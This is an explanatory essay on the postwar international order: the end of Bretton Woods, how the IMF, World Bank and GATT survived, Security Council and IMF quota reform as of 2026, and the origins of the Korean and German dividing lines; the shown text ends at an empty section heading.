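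Governments tried to restore fixed rates in December 1971, when they agreed on new ones, with a gold price of $38 an ounce and margins of 2.25 per cent. The United States devalued again in February 1973, and by March the main currencies were floating. Floating broke the IMF's central rule, and members took five years to change it. They agreed on the main terms in Jamaica in January 1976, and the amended Articles came into force on 1 April 1978. Each member may now choose its own exchange-rate arrangement but may not tie its currency to gold.

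### Design flaw or American policy

On one view the system was bound to fail, because reserves could grow only if the United States made more promises to pay out gold from a limited stock. Exchange rates were also slow to adjust, which made this worse. Countries with surpluses had little reason to revalue, those with deficits put off devaluing, and the United States had no simple way to change its own rate.

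The rival explanation is American policy. US consumer prices rose by less than 2 per cent a year in the early 1960s and by almost 6 per cent in 1970, after the government increased spending on the Vietnam War and domestic programmes without matching taxes. Under fixed rates, other countries had to accept some of that inflation or stop buying dollars. On this account, a more cautious Federal Reserve could have kept them willing to hold the dollars they had.

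*Federal Reserve Policy and Bretton Woods* (Bordo and Humpage, 2014) argues that the Treasury's efforts to protect the dollar helped cause the system's collapse. The Treasury used the gold pool, capital controls and other stopgaps. Because these measures made the Treasury responsible for the international side of policy, the Federal Reserve felt freer to concentrate on domestic aims, and its inflationary policy eventually destroyed the system.

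The timing suggests that neither the system's design nor American inflation is enough to explain the collapse on its own. Total foreign claims exceeded the gold stock for about eleven years before Nixon acted, and official claims for about seven, so the imbalance did not by itself cause a collapse. Low inflation would have slowed the growth of claims, but with a fixed gold price and no large alternative reserve, the ratio of gold to dollars would still have fallen. The design made a run possible, and American inflation gave dollar holders a much better reason to start one. With stable American prices, the system might well have lasted into the later 1970s, though growing private capital flows would still have made fixed rates harder to defend.

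The 1944 wording on the dollar probably played only a small part in this. Conway thinks the dollar would have become the main reserve currency without it, and that Nixon would almost certainly have closed the gold window anyway. More broadly, Conway concludes that specific rules made the agreement fragile, and that White and his assistant had deliberately kept much of it vague.

### Why the IMF and World Bank outlived the rule

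The IMF's original Articles gave it six purposes, of which exchange stability was only one. They also described it as a "permanent institution" for consultation. Only a decision of its governors could close it, so it could continue without a vote when par values collapsed.

The IMF also had its own resources. Members had contributed gold and their own currencies, and borrowers paid charges in gold. Its staff owed their duty to the IMF alone and had decades of experience with governments in financial trouble. These resources and experience made keeping the IMF more useful than replacing it.

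The amendment rule also helped, because most changes needed the support of only three-fifths of members with four-fifths of the votes, and only a few clauses required unanimity. The United States was the only country with enough votes to block a change by itself, whereas every permanent member of the Security Council can veto amendments to the UN Charter. Once the Americans and the main European governments agreed to legalise floating exchange rates, a few dissenters could not stop them. Members have amended the Articles seven times, and the current text, the IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2020), includes changes that took effect in January 2016.

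Legal flexibility mattered mainly because governments still needed loans. The IMF had always lent to members with payments problems, and these continued under floating rates. After oil prices rose in 1973, it lent to countries that could not pay for their imports. Britain borrowed in 1976, and from 1982 the IMF took a leading part in managing the Latin American debt crisis. It attached conditions on budgets, credit and other policies to its loans, which gave it more influence over some borrowers than it had ever had by overseeing their exchange rates.

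Surveillance, the regular review of members' economic policies, replaced the approval of par values. The 1978 amendment required the IMF to exercise "firm surveillance" over exchange-rate policies. This already had a basis in the 1944 text, which let the IMF give members its views privately and, by a two-thirds vote, publish a report on policies that threatened the international balance. The British had objected because, as Goldenweiser put it, they did not like to be told what to do. The discretion the Americans had insisted on proved easier to adapt than an automatic fund would have been. Conway adds that IMF officials had kept the institution going after the war by quietly bending many of its rules.

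The World Bank had less to replace because it never administered exchange rates. The delegates created it to finance reconstruction and development, and it raises most of its money by selling bonds backed by its members' capital. It first lent to western Europe in 1947. After the Marshall Plan took over that work in 1948, the Bank turned increasingly to poorer countries.

In 1944 the delegates also adopted a resolution to liquidate a third institution, the Bank for International Settlements, a Swiss-based bank for central banks that had opened in 1930. Nobody carried out the resolution, and the bank also still operates, which suggests how hard it is to close a useful financial organisation.

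### The failed trade organisation and provisional GATT

The planners wanted a trade organisation alongside the IMF and the World Bank. The International Trade Organization would have covered tariffs, employment, commodity agreements, investment and restrictive business practices. Fifty-three countries signed its charter in Havana in March 1948, after long negotiations that filled the text with exceptions. American business groups disliked it, some because it allowed too many controls and others because it threatened their protection from imports. Congress never voted on it, and in December 1950 the Truman administration announced that it would stop seeking approval.

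By then a stopgap, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), was already working. In 1947 twenty-three governments had met in Geneva to cut tariffs without waiting for the full charter. The American negotiators were short of time because the president's authority to make tariff deals would expire in June 1948. The negotiators wrote the cuts into GATT, with enough of the draft charter's trade rules to stop governments from cancelling the benefits by other means.

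Eight of the governments began to apply GATT "provisionally" on 1 January 1948. Their protocol required a country to follow many of the rules only so far as its existing laws allowed, and let it leave on sixty days' notice. These terms made GATT easy to accept, particularly for the United States, whose administration could join under powers it already had. GATT had no formal organisation, so its secretariat came from the interim commission for the trade organisation that never opened.

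Each round of negotiations then gave members more to lose by leaving, because they exchanged tariff cuts and the most-favoured-nation rule required each member to give all the others its best terms. The provisional agreement lasted forty-seven years, until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it on 1 January 1995 and kept the GATT text as part of its own rules. The more ambitious trade organisation had failed, but GATT asked less of governments at the start, which gave them time to develop an interest in keeping it.

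### The institutions in 2026

The United States remains in the IMF and the World Bank but wants them to do less. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* (2026) examines what the IMF has given up to survive. In a statement for the two institutions' October 2026 meetings in Bangkok, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the IMF had sufficient resources and that his government remained committed to it. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that he also asked both to freeze or cut their executive boards' budgets and salaries. He welcomed plans to end World Bank lending to China and Poland, and called on the Bank to drop its ban on financing oil and gas extraction.

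Bessent also wanted the IMF to say more about exchange rates and other policies that cause large trade imbalances. He said the IMF had been founded to prevent such distortions and must speak up "or risk being sidelined". The role he described is close to the IMF's purpose in 1944, although it now must rely mostly on analysis and persuasion.

The WTO is in a weaker position. In October 2026 US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the most-favoured-nation rule, which GATT was built around, produced free riders and "warrants reform" (IANS, *US Trade Representative calls for MFN reform, questions WTO*, 2026). The same month, the United States criticised the WTO's head for accepting the deposit of an electronic-commerce agreement among only some members, while the European Union defended her right to do so (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*,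 2026).

WTO members are discussing reform of the organisation's decision-making, basic principles, treatment of developing countries and rules on unfair competition. The WTO (2026) reported a clear shift towards more substantive talks. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) is more sceptical, noting that after several years members were still debating how to hold the discussion. Members hope to have some result for a ministerial conference in 2028.

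## Seats and votes that still reflect the power of 1945

The founders of the UN and the IMF ranked countries largely by their importance to the wartime alliance, but they recorded the ranking in different ways. Article 23 of the UN Charter names five permanent members. The IMF's Articles gave each member a quota, which set its contribution and most of its votes, and let the five members with the largest quotas appoint their own directors. India moved into the top five when the Soviet Union stayed out, and Japan overtook it in 1970. Neither change required an amendment to the Articles.

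### How far the Security Council has drifted

Fifty-one countries founded the UN, when most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule. Only four of the founders were African: Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa.

| Measure | 1945 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN members | 51 | 193 |
| African members | 4 | 54 |
| Countries competing for each elected Council seat | About 8 | About 19 |
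| Permanent members' share of world population | About 40%, or well over half with their colonies | About 25% |
| Permanent members' share of world output | About 52% (1950) | About 42% |

The output shares adjust for price differences between countries, and the earlier one is based on estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. At market exchange rates, the five still produce about half of world output.

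China is the main reason the five permanent members still hold as large a share of world output and population as they do. The other four's share of output fell from about 47 per cent to about 22 per cent, and their share of population fell from about 17 per cent to less than 8 per cent. In 1945 China was the poorest of the five, and its claim to be a great power looked the weakest.

Africa has three of the Council's ten elected seats, or a fifth of all fifteen seats. That is roughly in line with its share of the world's population, but well below its share of UN members. Asia does worse by population, with nearly three-fifths of the world's people and usually three seats, including China's. African countries mainly object that none of them has a permanent seat, since elected members leave after two years.

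### How Mikesell built the quota formula

In April 1943 Harry Dexter White asked Raymond Mikesell, a young economist at the US Treasury, for a formula for IMF quotas that would give the results White already had in mind. Mikesell recalled in a memoir half a century later that the American quota was to be about $2.9 billion and the British quota, including the colonies, about half that. The Soviet Union would come just below Britain, and China would be fourth. Roosevelt and his Secretary of State had agreed on this order, and White did not mind where France ranked.

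Mikesell had a few days, a desk calculator and poor data. He tried dozens of combinations of weights before he found one that gave roughly the right answer:

Quota = (0.02*Y* + 0.05*R* + 0.10*M* + 0.10*V*) × (1 + *X*/*Y*)

Here *Y* is national income, *R* is holdings of gold and dollars, *M* is average imports, *V* is the largest variation in exports and *X* is average exports. The income and gold terms in the formula favoured the United States, while the trade terms helped Britain. Nobody had reliable figures for Soviet or Chinese income, and Mikesell admitted to taking some freedom with the estimates.

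At Bretton Woods, Mikesell gave the quota committee a rambling talk on the factors involved without revealing the formula. The delegates seem to have understood that the exercise was political, and they bargained over the results. *An Insider's View of the Bretton Woods Negotiations* (Economist's View, 2006) adds that Mikesell supplied White with data to use against Keynes's attempts to protect British interests.

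| Country | Share of quotas agreed in 1944 | Share of quotas in 2026 | Approximate share of world output, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.3% | 17.4% | 26% |
| United Kingdom | 14.8% | 4.2% | 3% |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 13.6% (never taken up) | 2.7% | 2% |
| China | 6.3% | 6.4% | 17% |
| France | 5.1% | 4.2% | 3% |
| India | 4.5% | 2.8% | 4% |
| Japan | Not a member | 6.5% | 4% |
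| Germany | Not a member | 5.6% | 4% |

The output shares use market exchange rates. China's quota share is almost the same as in White's ranking, although China now produces about a sixth of the world's output. Most of the other quota shares have changed a lot. Britain and France have identical quotas because they agreed to equal rank in 1990 to settle a dispute.

Versions of Mikesell's formula remained in use until 2008. The formula that replaced it gives output half the weight. On recent data it would give China roughly twice its present share, but members have never applied it mechanically.

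### The 85 per cent threshold

At the IMF, changes to quotas and amendments to the Articles need 85 per cent of the votes, so any member with more than 15 per cent has a veto. Only the United States has that much, with about 16.5 per cent. Its share of votes is a little less than its share of quotas because every member also gets an equal number of basic votes. Japan, the next largest member, has about 6 per cent. The five original BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) have about 14 per cent between them, just too little to block a decision.

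When IMF members legalised floating exchange rates in 1978, they also raised the share of votes needed for amendments from four-fifths to 85 per cent. The change has let the United States keep its veto over amendments even as its share of the votes has fallen. Under the original rule, it would have lost the veto in the 1980s.

The United States' veto at the IMF is narrower than its veto on the Security Council. The IMF's board decides on most loans by a simple majority, so the United States has to find allies to stop one.

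### Why quota shares moved and permanent seats did not

IMF quotas are easier to change than permanent seats on the UN Security Council, partly because of the rules. The IMF's Articles require a general review of quotas at least every five years, so governments have to discuss the subject even when some would prefer not to. Quotas are also easy to adjust in small steps. The IMF cannot change a member's quota without its consent, but it can reduce that member's share by raising other quotas. If two members have 50 units each and one rises to 75, the other's share falls from 50 to 40 per cent even though its quota stays the same. A permanent seat cannot shrink in this way, and changing the list of permanent members requires a Charter amendment that all five must ratify.

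Phillip Lipscy, a political scientist, offers a broader explanation in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015). He argues that members get a larger say when they can easily leave, use another organisation or build a rival. Where an institution faces little competition, its dominant members can refuse to give them one. Lipscy tests this on the IMF and the World Bank, which have nearly the same members and similar voting rules. Many organisations can lend for a dam, but a financial crisis calls for large sums at short notice and political cover for unpopular conditions, which favours a single universal lender. Lipscy therefore expects voting shares to adjust faster at the World Bank, and he finds that they did.

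The IMF is thus the rigid institution in Lipscy's comparison, and its recent history fits that description. ECIPE's *The Tragedy of International Organizations in a World Order in Turmoil* recounts that members raised Japan's share in the early 1990s and those of emerging economies in the 2000s. *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions* (Nordquist and Christoph, 2024) calls the 2010 review the last successful reform. The US Congress took five years to approve it. By the time it did, in December 2015, Britain, Germany and about fifty other countries had agreed to join China's new Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The timing suits Lipscy's argument, but that bank competes with the World Bank much more than with the IMF.

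China is the harder case. Few countries have better outside options, since it has founded or co-founded two development banks and lends to other central banks through currency swaps. Yet the next review ended in early 2020 with no change, and ECIPE attributes the American refusal largely to a wish to keep China's influence from growing. In an essay for the Bretton Woods Committee, Mandeng describes an underlying disagreement between governments that treat a larger share as a reward for the right kind of contribution and those that think withholding it drives countries out of the system.

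The latest review, which the IMF's governors concluded in December 2023, raises every quota by half and so leaves members' shares unchanged. The increase has not taken effect, because it needs American consent. In October 2026 Bessent was still seeking approval from Congress, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*. Under principles that the IMF (2026) published in April, shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, but without "excessive change" for any member in a single review.

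Lipscy's theory predicts very little change on the Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force in a way that binds every UN member, and no group of countries can recreate this power elsewhere. Indonesia left the UN in January 1965 over Malaysia's election to the Council and began organising a rival body, but it returned in September 1966 without winning any concession. Strong countries can sometimes act without the Council, as NATO did over Kosovo in 1999, but most of those best able to do so already have permanent seats.

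The comparison between the Council and the IMF cannot show how much of the difference comes from outside options, because the two also have very different amendment rules. Lipscy's comparison of the IMF and the World Bank is better evidence for the theory. The rule that all permanent members must ratify an amendment would probably be enough to explain the Council's result.

### Council reform in autumn 2026

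Nearly every government says it wants a larger Council. Since 2005, the African Union has called for at least two permanent seats, with the veto for as long as others have it. In September 2026, Kenya's president, William Ruto, told the Assembly that its promise of equality "ends at the doors of the security council", as ABC News' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026) reports. Botswana's president, Duma Boko, similarly asked for developing countries to have a voice in setting standards and safeguards for artificial intelligence.

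India, Brazil, Germany and Japan, known as the G4, support one another's claims to permanent seats. Open Magazine's *18 Years of Talks, No Reform* (2026) describes their call in September for more permanent and elected seats and for negotiations on a written text. Uniting for Consensus, a group led by Italy and Pakistan, opposes any new individual permanent member and wants more elected seats.

States seeking reform also disagree about the veto. In October India's ambassador said permanent members without a veto would be "second-class", according to Daily Pioneer's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be "second-class"* (2026). Pakistan's delegate replied in effect that more vetoes would mean more paralysis, and wanted the veto abolished or severely restricted, as Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis': Pakistan urges abolition or curbs on UNSC veto power* (2026) reports.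 Both have a point. Six new permanent members with full rights would mean that eleven governments could block a draft resolution, up from five. Without the veto, the new members would gain little beyond continuity. In 2005 the G4 proposed a compromise under which new permanent members would not use the veto until a review fifteen years later.

India's ambassador also argued that the 1965 enlargement strengthened the permanent members, because it changed their ratio to elected members from 5:6 to 5:10. But that change reduced their share of the seats from 45 to 33 per cent, which suggests it weakened them.

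Russia supports seats for Africa, Asia and Latin America but not for more Western countries, which would rule out Germany and probably Japan. It also rejects any erosion of the permanent members' powers, as allAfrica's *Reform, or Lose Trust* (2026) reports. China says Africa should have priority and has shown interest in rotating regional seats. But it wants members to settle all the main issues as a package, and opposes deadlines and early negotiations on a text, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). If the issues must be settled together, a dispute over any one of them can hold up an African seat. France and Britain have long backed permanent seats for the G4 and for Africa. The United States supported two permanent African seats in 2024, under President Biden, but did not want to extend the veto to them.

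In July the Assembly again carried the talks on Security Council reform over to its next session. India said a few countries were holding reform hostage, according to IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026). A Russian deputy foreign minister expected the next round to start in December and said no plan yet had broad support, according to Sputnik's *俄外交部：联合国安理会改革问题将于12月谈判中讨论* (2026). No result had been reported by 5 December.

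### The "enemy state" clauses

The Charter also retains provisions against the enemy states of the Second World War. Article 53 forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Council's authorisation, except for measures against renewed aggression by a former enemy state. Under Article 107, nothing in the Charter invalidates action the victors took or authorised against such a state as a result of the war. The term covers any country that fought a signatory of the Charter in that war, including Japan, Germany and Italy, which have all been UN members for decades.

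In 1995 the UN General Assembly called the Charter's "enemy state" clauses obsolete, with China voting in favour. Heads of government agreed in 2005 that the clauses should go, but member states have never made the amendment, so they remain in force.

In November 2025, during a dispute over Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan, the Chinese embassy in Tokyo said the UN Charter's enemy state clauses permit military action against renewed Japanese aggression without the Security Council's approval. Takaichi asked the General Assembly to delete the clauses on 22 September 2026. Six days later a Chinese envoy rejected the request, calling them "extremely relevant today", according to Xinhua's *UN Charter "enemy state clauses" should stay* (2026). Huang (2026), in *Reaffirming the "Enemy State Clauses" is essential*, notes that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, had also reaffirmed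 their validity.

These are political uses of the clauses, and neither government has acted under them. China's reading is also legally weak, because Article 53 concerns regional arrangements, Article 107 concerns the consequences of a war that ended in 1945, and the Charter promises all members sovereign equality. But the amendment rule that protects the veto also lets China block the clauses' removal, even though most members consider them obsolete.

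### Whether lost legitimacy has changed behaviour

An institution has a legitimacy deficit when it loses acceptance because its members no longer consider its distribution of seats or votes fair. Complaints about such deficits are common, but there is less evidence that the deficits change how governments act.

The clearest case is from 1998. The Council had imposed sanctions on Libya over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland, and African leaders resolved to stop observing them unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. The two governments had resisted this, but that August they agreed to a trial in the Netherlands. The African leaders objected more to how the Council had handled the case than to its membership. Support for the sanctions was already weakening elsewhere, but the threat not to comply probably helped persuade the two governments.

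After the financial crisis of 1997, Asian governments built up large reserves and created a regional network of currency swaps to avoid having to borrow from the IMF again. The IMF's harsh loan conditions were probably a stronger motive than the governments' small voting shares, though more votes would have given them more influence over the conditions.

Governments nonetheless continue to take part in both institutions. No country has left the UN since Indonesia returned, and governments in financial trouble still borrow from the IMF. Even countries that call the Council unrepresentative compete for its elected seats. India, among its harshest critics, is seeking a seat for 2028–29.

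## The division of Korea at the 38th parallel

Unlike the UN Charter and the IMF's Articles, which contain amendment procedures, the line that divided Korea in 1945 came with no procedure for changing or removing it, because the officers who chose it were only deciding which army would disarm the Japanese on each side.

### The night of 10–11 August 1945

The Soviet Union entered the war against Japan on 9 August, and its troops soon moved into northern Korea. The nearest American troops were 600 miles away on Okinawa. In Washington, the State Department wanted American forces to take the Japanese surrender as far north as they could, but the Army had few troops to send. John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, asked two colonels, Dean Rusk and Charles Bonesteel, to go into an adjoining room and find a line that reconciled the State Department's aim with the Army's limits.

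According to Schnabel's official US Army history, *Policy and Direction* (1972), Bonesteel had thirty minutes to dictate a paragraph of General Order No. 1, which told Japanese forces across the Far East whom to surrender to. He first thought of following provincial boundaries, but the only map in his office was not good enough. The 38th parallel ran roughly through the middle of the country and put the capital Seoul and a nearby prisoner-of-war camp on the American side. It also left enough land to give the British and Chinese a share if four powers ended up administering Korea.

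In his 1991 memoir, quoted in Fry's *National Geographic, Korea, and the 38th Parallel* (2013), Rusk wrote that the map came from *National Geographic*. The two men looked for a natural boundary just north of Seoul, found none and settled on the parallel. Rusk admitted that neither of them was an expert on Korea.

The memoir dates the meeting to 14 August, but Rusk's 1950 memorandum, printed by the US State Department, gives the night of 10–11 August. The earlier date is much more likely. Rusk wrote the memorandum only five years after the event, and by 14 August other officials had been discussing the draft for three days. Before dawn on the 11th, Admiral Matthias Gardner suggested the 39th parallel instead, which would have put the Manchurian port of Dairen in the American zone. General George Lincoln, who was guiding the draft through the committees, thought the Soviets would refuse. He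 telephoned the State Department, where James Dunn agreed and said Korea mattered more than Dairen.

Truman approved the order on 15 August and sent it to Moscow. In *Draft Message from Joseph Stalin to Harry S. Truman*, Stalin (1945) did not mention the 38th parallel and raised no objection to most of the order, but he asked to add the Kuril Islands and the northern half of Hokkaido. Truman agreed to add the Kurils but refused the request for Hokkaido.

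Rusk was surprised that the Soviets accepted the parallel, because he had expected them to insist on a line further south. Stalin may have hoped that restraint in Korea would earn him a share in the occupation of Japan, but he kept to the line even after Truman refused. Lee thinks that Manchuria mattered more to Stalin and that a buffer in northern Korea was enough. The line held at first without American troops to enforce it. According to *Korea and the Background of Conflict*, a chapter of Roy Appleman's official history of the Korean War, Soviet forces seem to have reached the parallel on 26 August, and the Americans landed on 8 September. Soviet troops who had entered Kaesong, just south of the line, left the same day.

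### The case for an earlier line at Potsdam

General John Hull, who headed the Army's Operations Division in 1945, remembered the line's origin differently. In a 1949 telephone interview, he said that the parallel "was established at Potsdam", where the Allied leaders met in July. His planners wanted two of Korea's three major ports in the American zone, so they drew a line just north of Seoul. Lee places this between 24 and 26 July.

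Lee gives three main reasons to take Hull seriously. First, Lincoln worked for Hull, and Rusk and Bonesteel worked for Lincoln, so the July line could easily have reached them. Second, the 10–11 August minutes of the committee that handled the surrender order mention neither the parallel nor Rusk, so the usual account also depends on memory. Third, the surviving *National Geographic* map has only the 35th and 40th parallels printed on it. Somebody drew the 38th by hand, which Lee takes as a sign that Rusk's account concealed earlier planning.

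The map proves little, since officers who had just chosen a parallel would naturally mark it. The missing minutes weaken the August account but don't support the July one. Hull's testimony also changed. In 1952 he told Appleman that the line ran generally along the 38th parallel but not exactly on it. Gardner, who had also been at Potsdam, denied that anyone had settled on the parallel there.

Some historians go further and suspect a secret Soviet–American pact at Potsdam. Hull said that Secretary of State James Byrnes had presented the line to the Soviets, but added that he was not sure what Byrnes had done with it. The conference records contain an agreement on a line across Indochina but none for Korea. If the two governments had already agreed on the 38th parallel, Gardner would have had little reason to propose the 39th in August. Lee also considers a pact unlikely.

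Hull's staff probably sketched a line in July for much the same reason as Rusk and Bonesteel, to keep Seoul on the American side. Schnabel denies any connection between the Potsdam planning and the later decision, but this is hard to prove either way. Officials were still debating the exact line on 11 August, so the choice of the 38th parallel does not date from Potsdam, though the wish for an American zone around Seoul may.

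### From two occupations to two states

The parallel cut across six north–south railways and twelve rivers. It also separated the south's rice fields from the north's fertiliser plants, and the south got almost all of its electricity from the north. Both halves had good economic reasons to reunite.

The State Department wanted to combine the two zones' civil administrations as soon as the Japanese surrendered, perhaps under a council of the occupying commanders. It had no agreement with Moscow to do this. The department's *Policies of the United States toward Korea* records that American commanders tried to work with their Soviet counterparts to settle problems caused by the division, but failed.

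In December 1945 the Soviet, American and British foreign ministers agreed on a plan for the whole country. A joint Soviet–American commission would help form a provisional Korean government, and four powers would then supervise Korea for up to five years. Many Koreans wanted independence at once and protested. When the commission met in March 1946, the Soviet delegates refused to consult parties that opposed the plan. This would have excluded much of the southern right but not the Communists, who now supported the plan. The Americans refused to accept this, and the talks stopped in May. A second round in 1947 failed over the same question.

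For both the United States and the Soviet Union, keeping half of Korea was safer than risking it to gain the whole country. If the Americans had accepted the Soviet terms, Communists and their allies would probably have dominated the provisional government. If the Soviets had accepted a national election by population, about 70 per cent of the voters would have been in the American zone. Korean leaders soon had their own reasons to resist a merger. In the north, the new authorities gave landlords' land to tenant farmers in the spring of 1946, and a united government might have reversed this. In the south, politicians who had gained office under the Americans could expect to lose it under a coalition with the Communists.

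The United States took the question of Korea's future to the UN, which voted in November 1947 to supervise elections throughout Korea. The Soviet Union refused to let the UN commission into the north. The south voted alone on 10 May 1948, and the government of the Republic of Korea took office in Seoul on 15 August with Syngman Rhee as president. The Democratic People's Republic of Korea followed in Pyongyang in September under Kim Il Sung, and both governments claimed the whole country.

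Whichever power withdrew its troops first took a similar risk, because the other's army might stay. The Soviet Union could accept that risk because it was leaving a stronger Korean army in the north than the Americans were building in the south. It announced on 25 December 1948 that its forces had gone, and the last American combat troops left in June 1949. By then North and South Korean soldiers were crossing the parallel to attack each other.

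### The war and the armistice line

On 25 June 1950 North Korea invaded the South and within weeks held most of it. American-led UN forces drove the invaders back, crossed the parallel that October and advanced towards the Chinese border. China then entered the war and pushed them south again. Each side had now tried to unify Korea by force, and each attempt had brought in a powerful foreign army to stop it. By July 1951 the front was not far from where the war had begun. According to the U.S. Army history of the war's later phase, it had stabilised and pressure for a settlement was growing.

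Negotiations took another two years, mainly because the two sides disagreed over whether prisoners could refuse to go home. Commanders of the UN, North Korean and Chinese forces signed the armistice on 27 July 1953. South Korea did not sign, because Rhee still wanted to unify the country by force. Fry puts the number of Koreans dead, injured or missing at 2.5 million, and Schnabel counts more than 142,000 American battle casualties.

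The armistice line follows the final battlefront, running south of the 38th parallel in the west, which left Kaesong in North Korea, and north of it in the east. Each side pulled its troops back two kilometres to create the demilitarised zone. The armistice is provisional, in effect until the parties amend it or replace it with a peaceful settlement. The signatories recommended a political conference within three months, but when governments finally discussed Korea at Geneva in 1954, they reached no agreement.

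A peace treaty has been difficult to reach partly because the concessions are hard to reverse. If the United States withdrew its troops before North Korea gave up its nuclear weapons, it would lose much of its ability to deter an attack on Seoul, which is about thirty miles from the line. If North Korea disarmed first, it would have to trust much richer countries with stronger conventional forces not to threaten it later. Leaving the armistice in place avoids both risks, though it requires two large armies to face each other indefinitely.

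### Why the 16th parallel lapsed

General Order No. 1 also divided Indochina, where the Japanese surrendered to Chinese Nationalist troops north of the 16th parallel and to the British south of it. Both this line and the 38th parallel were meant to divide responsibility for accepting the Japanese surrender, but the line in Indochina disappeared within about a year.

In the south, British forces helped France regain control and handed over to it in early 1946. In the north, the Chinese government agreed in February 1946 to withdraw its troops in return for France giving up its concessions and other old privileges in China. The troops had left by that autumn.

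Neither Britain nor China wanted to keep its half of Indochina, and neither had set up a government there that depended on its protection. Britain was short of troops and wanted France to return, while Chiang Kai-shek needed his soldiers for a civil war in China. France claimed both zones and had something to offer China in exchange for the northern one. Korea's former ruler was Japan, the defeated enemy, so nobody was in a position to take over both halves of Korea from the occupiers.

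War followed the end of Indochina's first temporary military line. Ho Chi Minh had declared Vietnam independent in September 1945, and by December 1946 his government was fighting France. In 1954 the Geneva conference drew another temporary military line, near the 17th parallel. This time rival Vietnamese governments formed on either side with foreign support, and the division lasted until North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975. Germany's occupation zones also became two states after the occupiers backed rival governments. A quickly drawn line seems to last when governments with armies come to depend on it, although there are too few cases to tell how much the strength of their foreign backers also mattered.

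### The two Koreas in 2026

| Measure | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the 1945 zone | 37,000 square miles | 48,000 square miles |
| Population in 1945 | About 21 million | About 9 million |
| Share of Korea's heavy manufacturing, 1940 | About 14% | About 86% |
| Population today | About 52 million | About 26 million |
| Income per head, 2025 | $36,963 | About $1,300 |

South Korea's central bank expects income per head to pass $40,000 in 2026, according to *Korea's GNI per capita to exceed $40,000 for 1st time in 2026* (Lee, 2026). The bank estimates the North's at about 1.87 million won, one twenty-eighth of the South's, as NewsTomato's *지난해 북한 경제 3.5% 성장…1인당 국민소득 187.3만원* (2026) reports. The northern figure is rough because North Korea publishes no official statistics and the bank has to rely on intelligence and trade data, as Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea growth topped 3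 pct for third straight year in 2025* explains, but no plausible error would close a gap this large. The North started with most of the heavy industry, so the division of factories at the line cannot explain why the South is richer today.

South Korea's constitution still requires the government to seek peaceful unification. President Lee Jae Myung has promised to respect the North's political system and not to absorb the North or commit hostile acts against it. His government calls its aim a peaceful two-state relationship oriented toward unification, which in effect means treating the North as a state (Choi, *Peace First*, 2026). On 15 August 2026, Lee proposed talks on formally ending the Korean War (The Korea Times, *Lee proposes talks with NK to formally end Korean War*, 2026).

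North Korea refuses to talk to the South. Kim Jong Un declared in December 2023 that the two Koreas were hostile states, and the North later demolished monuments to unification and cut the road and rail links. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the constitutional text published in November, which parliament amended in March, drops unification as a goal. It defines North Korea's territory as bordering China and Russia to the north and South Korea to the south, but does not specify exactly where the southern border runs on land or at sea.

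## Germany's occupation zones and the Oder–Neisse line

The Allies drew two lines across prewar Germany. One separated the Soviet occupation zone from the western zones and became the border between East and West Germany. The other, the Oder–Neisse line, separated Germany from Poland. Both held for 45 years without a peace treaty. In 1990 the inner German border disappeared and the Oder–Neisse line became permanent. The Allied documents of 1944 and 1945 described both lines as temporary, so they do little to explain these outcomes.

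### How the Allies drew the zones

In May 1943 the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, proposed that the Allies occupy all of Germany in three zones. He feared that without a joint plan the Soviet Union would make separate armistices in eastern Europe and build its own system there. That summer a committee under Clement Attlee, the deputy prime minister, drew up a plan that gave the Soviet Union the east, Britain the north-west and the United States the south-west. All three would share Berlin, which lay 110 miles inside the Soviet zone. Johnstone (1966), in *American Policy-Making Practices and the Origins of the U.S. Commitment*, finds that the committee's eastern line was largely the one the Allies later adopted.

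Roosevelt first looked closely at the zones on 19 November 1943, aboard the battleship *Iowa* on his way to meet Churchill and Stalin. He wanted the north-west for the United States, and on a *National Geographic* map he drew a proposed American zone that extended east to Berlin and Stettin. His lines ignored provincial borders, railways and economic regions, and the Allied planning staff in London at first thought the proposal was a practical joke.

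The War Department kept Roosevelt's map of the occupation zones from the State Department for three months. In January 1944 William Strang, the British delegate to the European Advisory Commission in London, presented the Attlee plan. The Soviet delegation accepted its eastern line on 18 February. A week later the War Department released Roosevelt's map, without explanation, as instructions for John Winant, the American delegate. Winant sent his adviser George Kennan to Washington to ask what it meant. Roosevelt chuckled at the mix-up and approved the line the British and Soviet delegates had already agreed on.

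Roosevelt cared a great deal about which western zone of Germany the United States would occupy, and he wanted the northwestern one. The State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom*, from February 1944, sets out his reasons. American troops would need the ports of Hamburg and Bremen, and he did not want responsibility for rebuilding France, Italy and the Balkans. He also said the United States would be "only too glad" to withdraw its forces from Europe as soon as it could. He gave way at Quebec in September, after Churchill promised him control of the ports of Bremen and Bremerhaven.

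The eastern line looked favorable to western officials because their armies had not yet landed in France, and some feared that Soviet troops would reach the Rhine first. Johnstone cannot explain why the Soviet government conceded so much so readily. The line looked less favorable by May 1945, when American and British troops had advanced more than a hundred miles into the Soviet zone in places. Churchill wanted to keep them there as leverage, but Truman refused, and they withdrew to the agreed line in early July.

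### Why a short occupation followed old provincial borders

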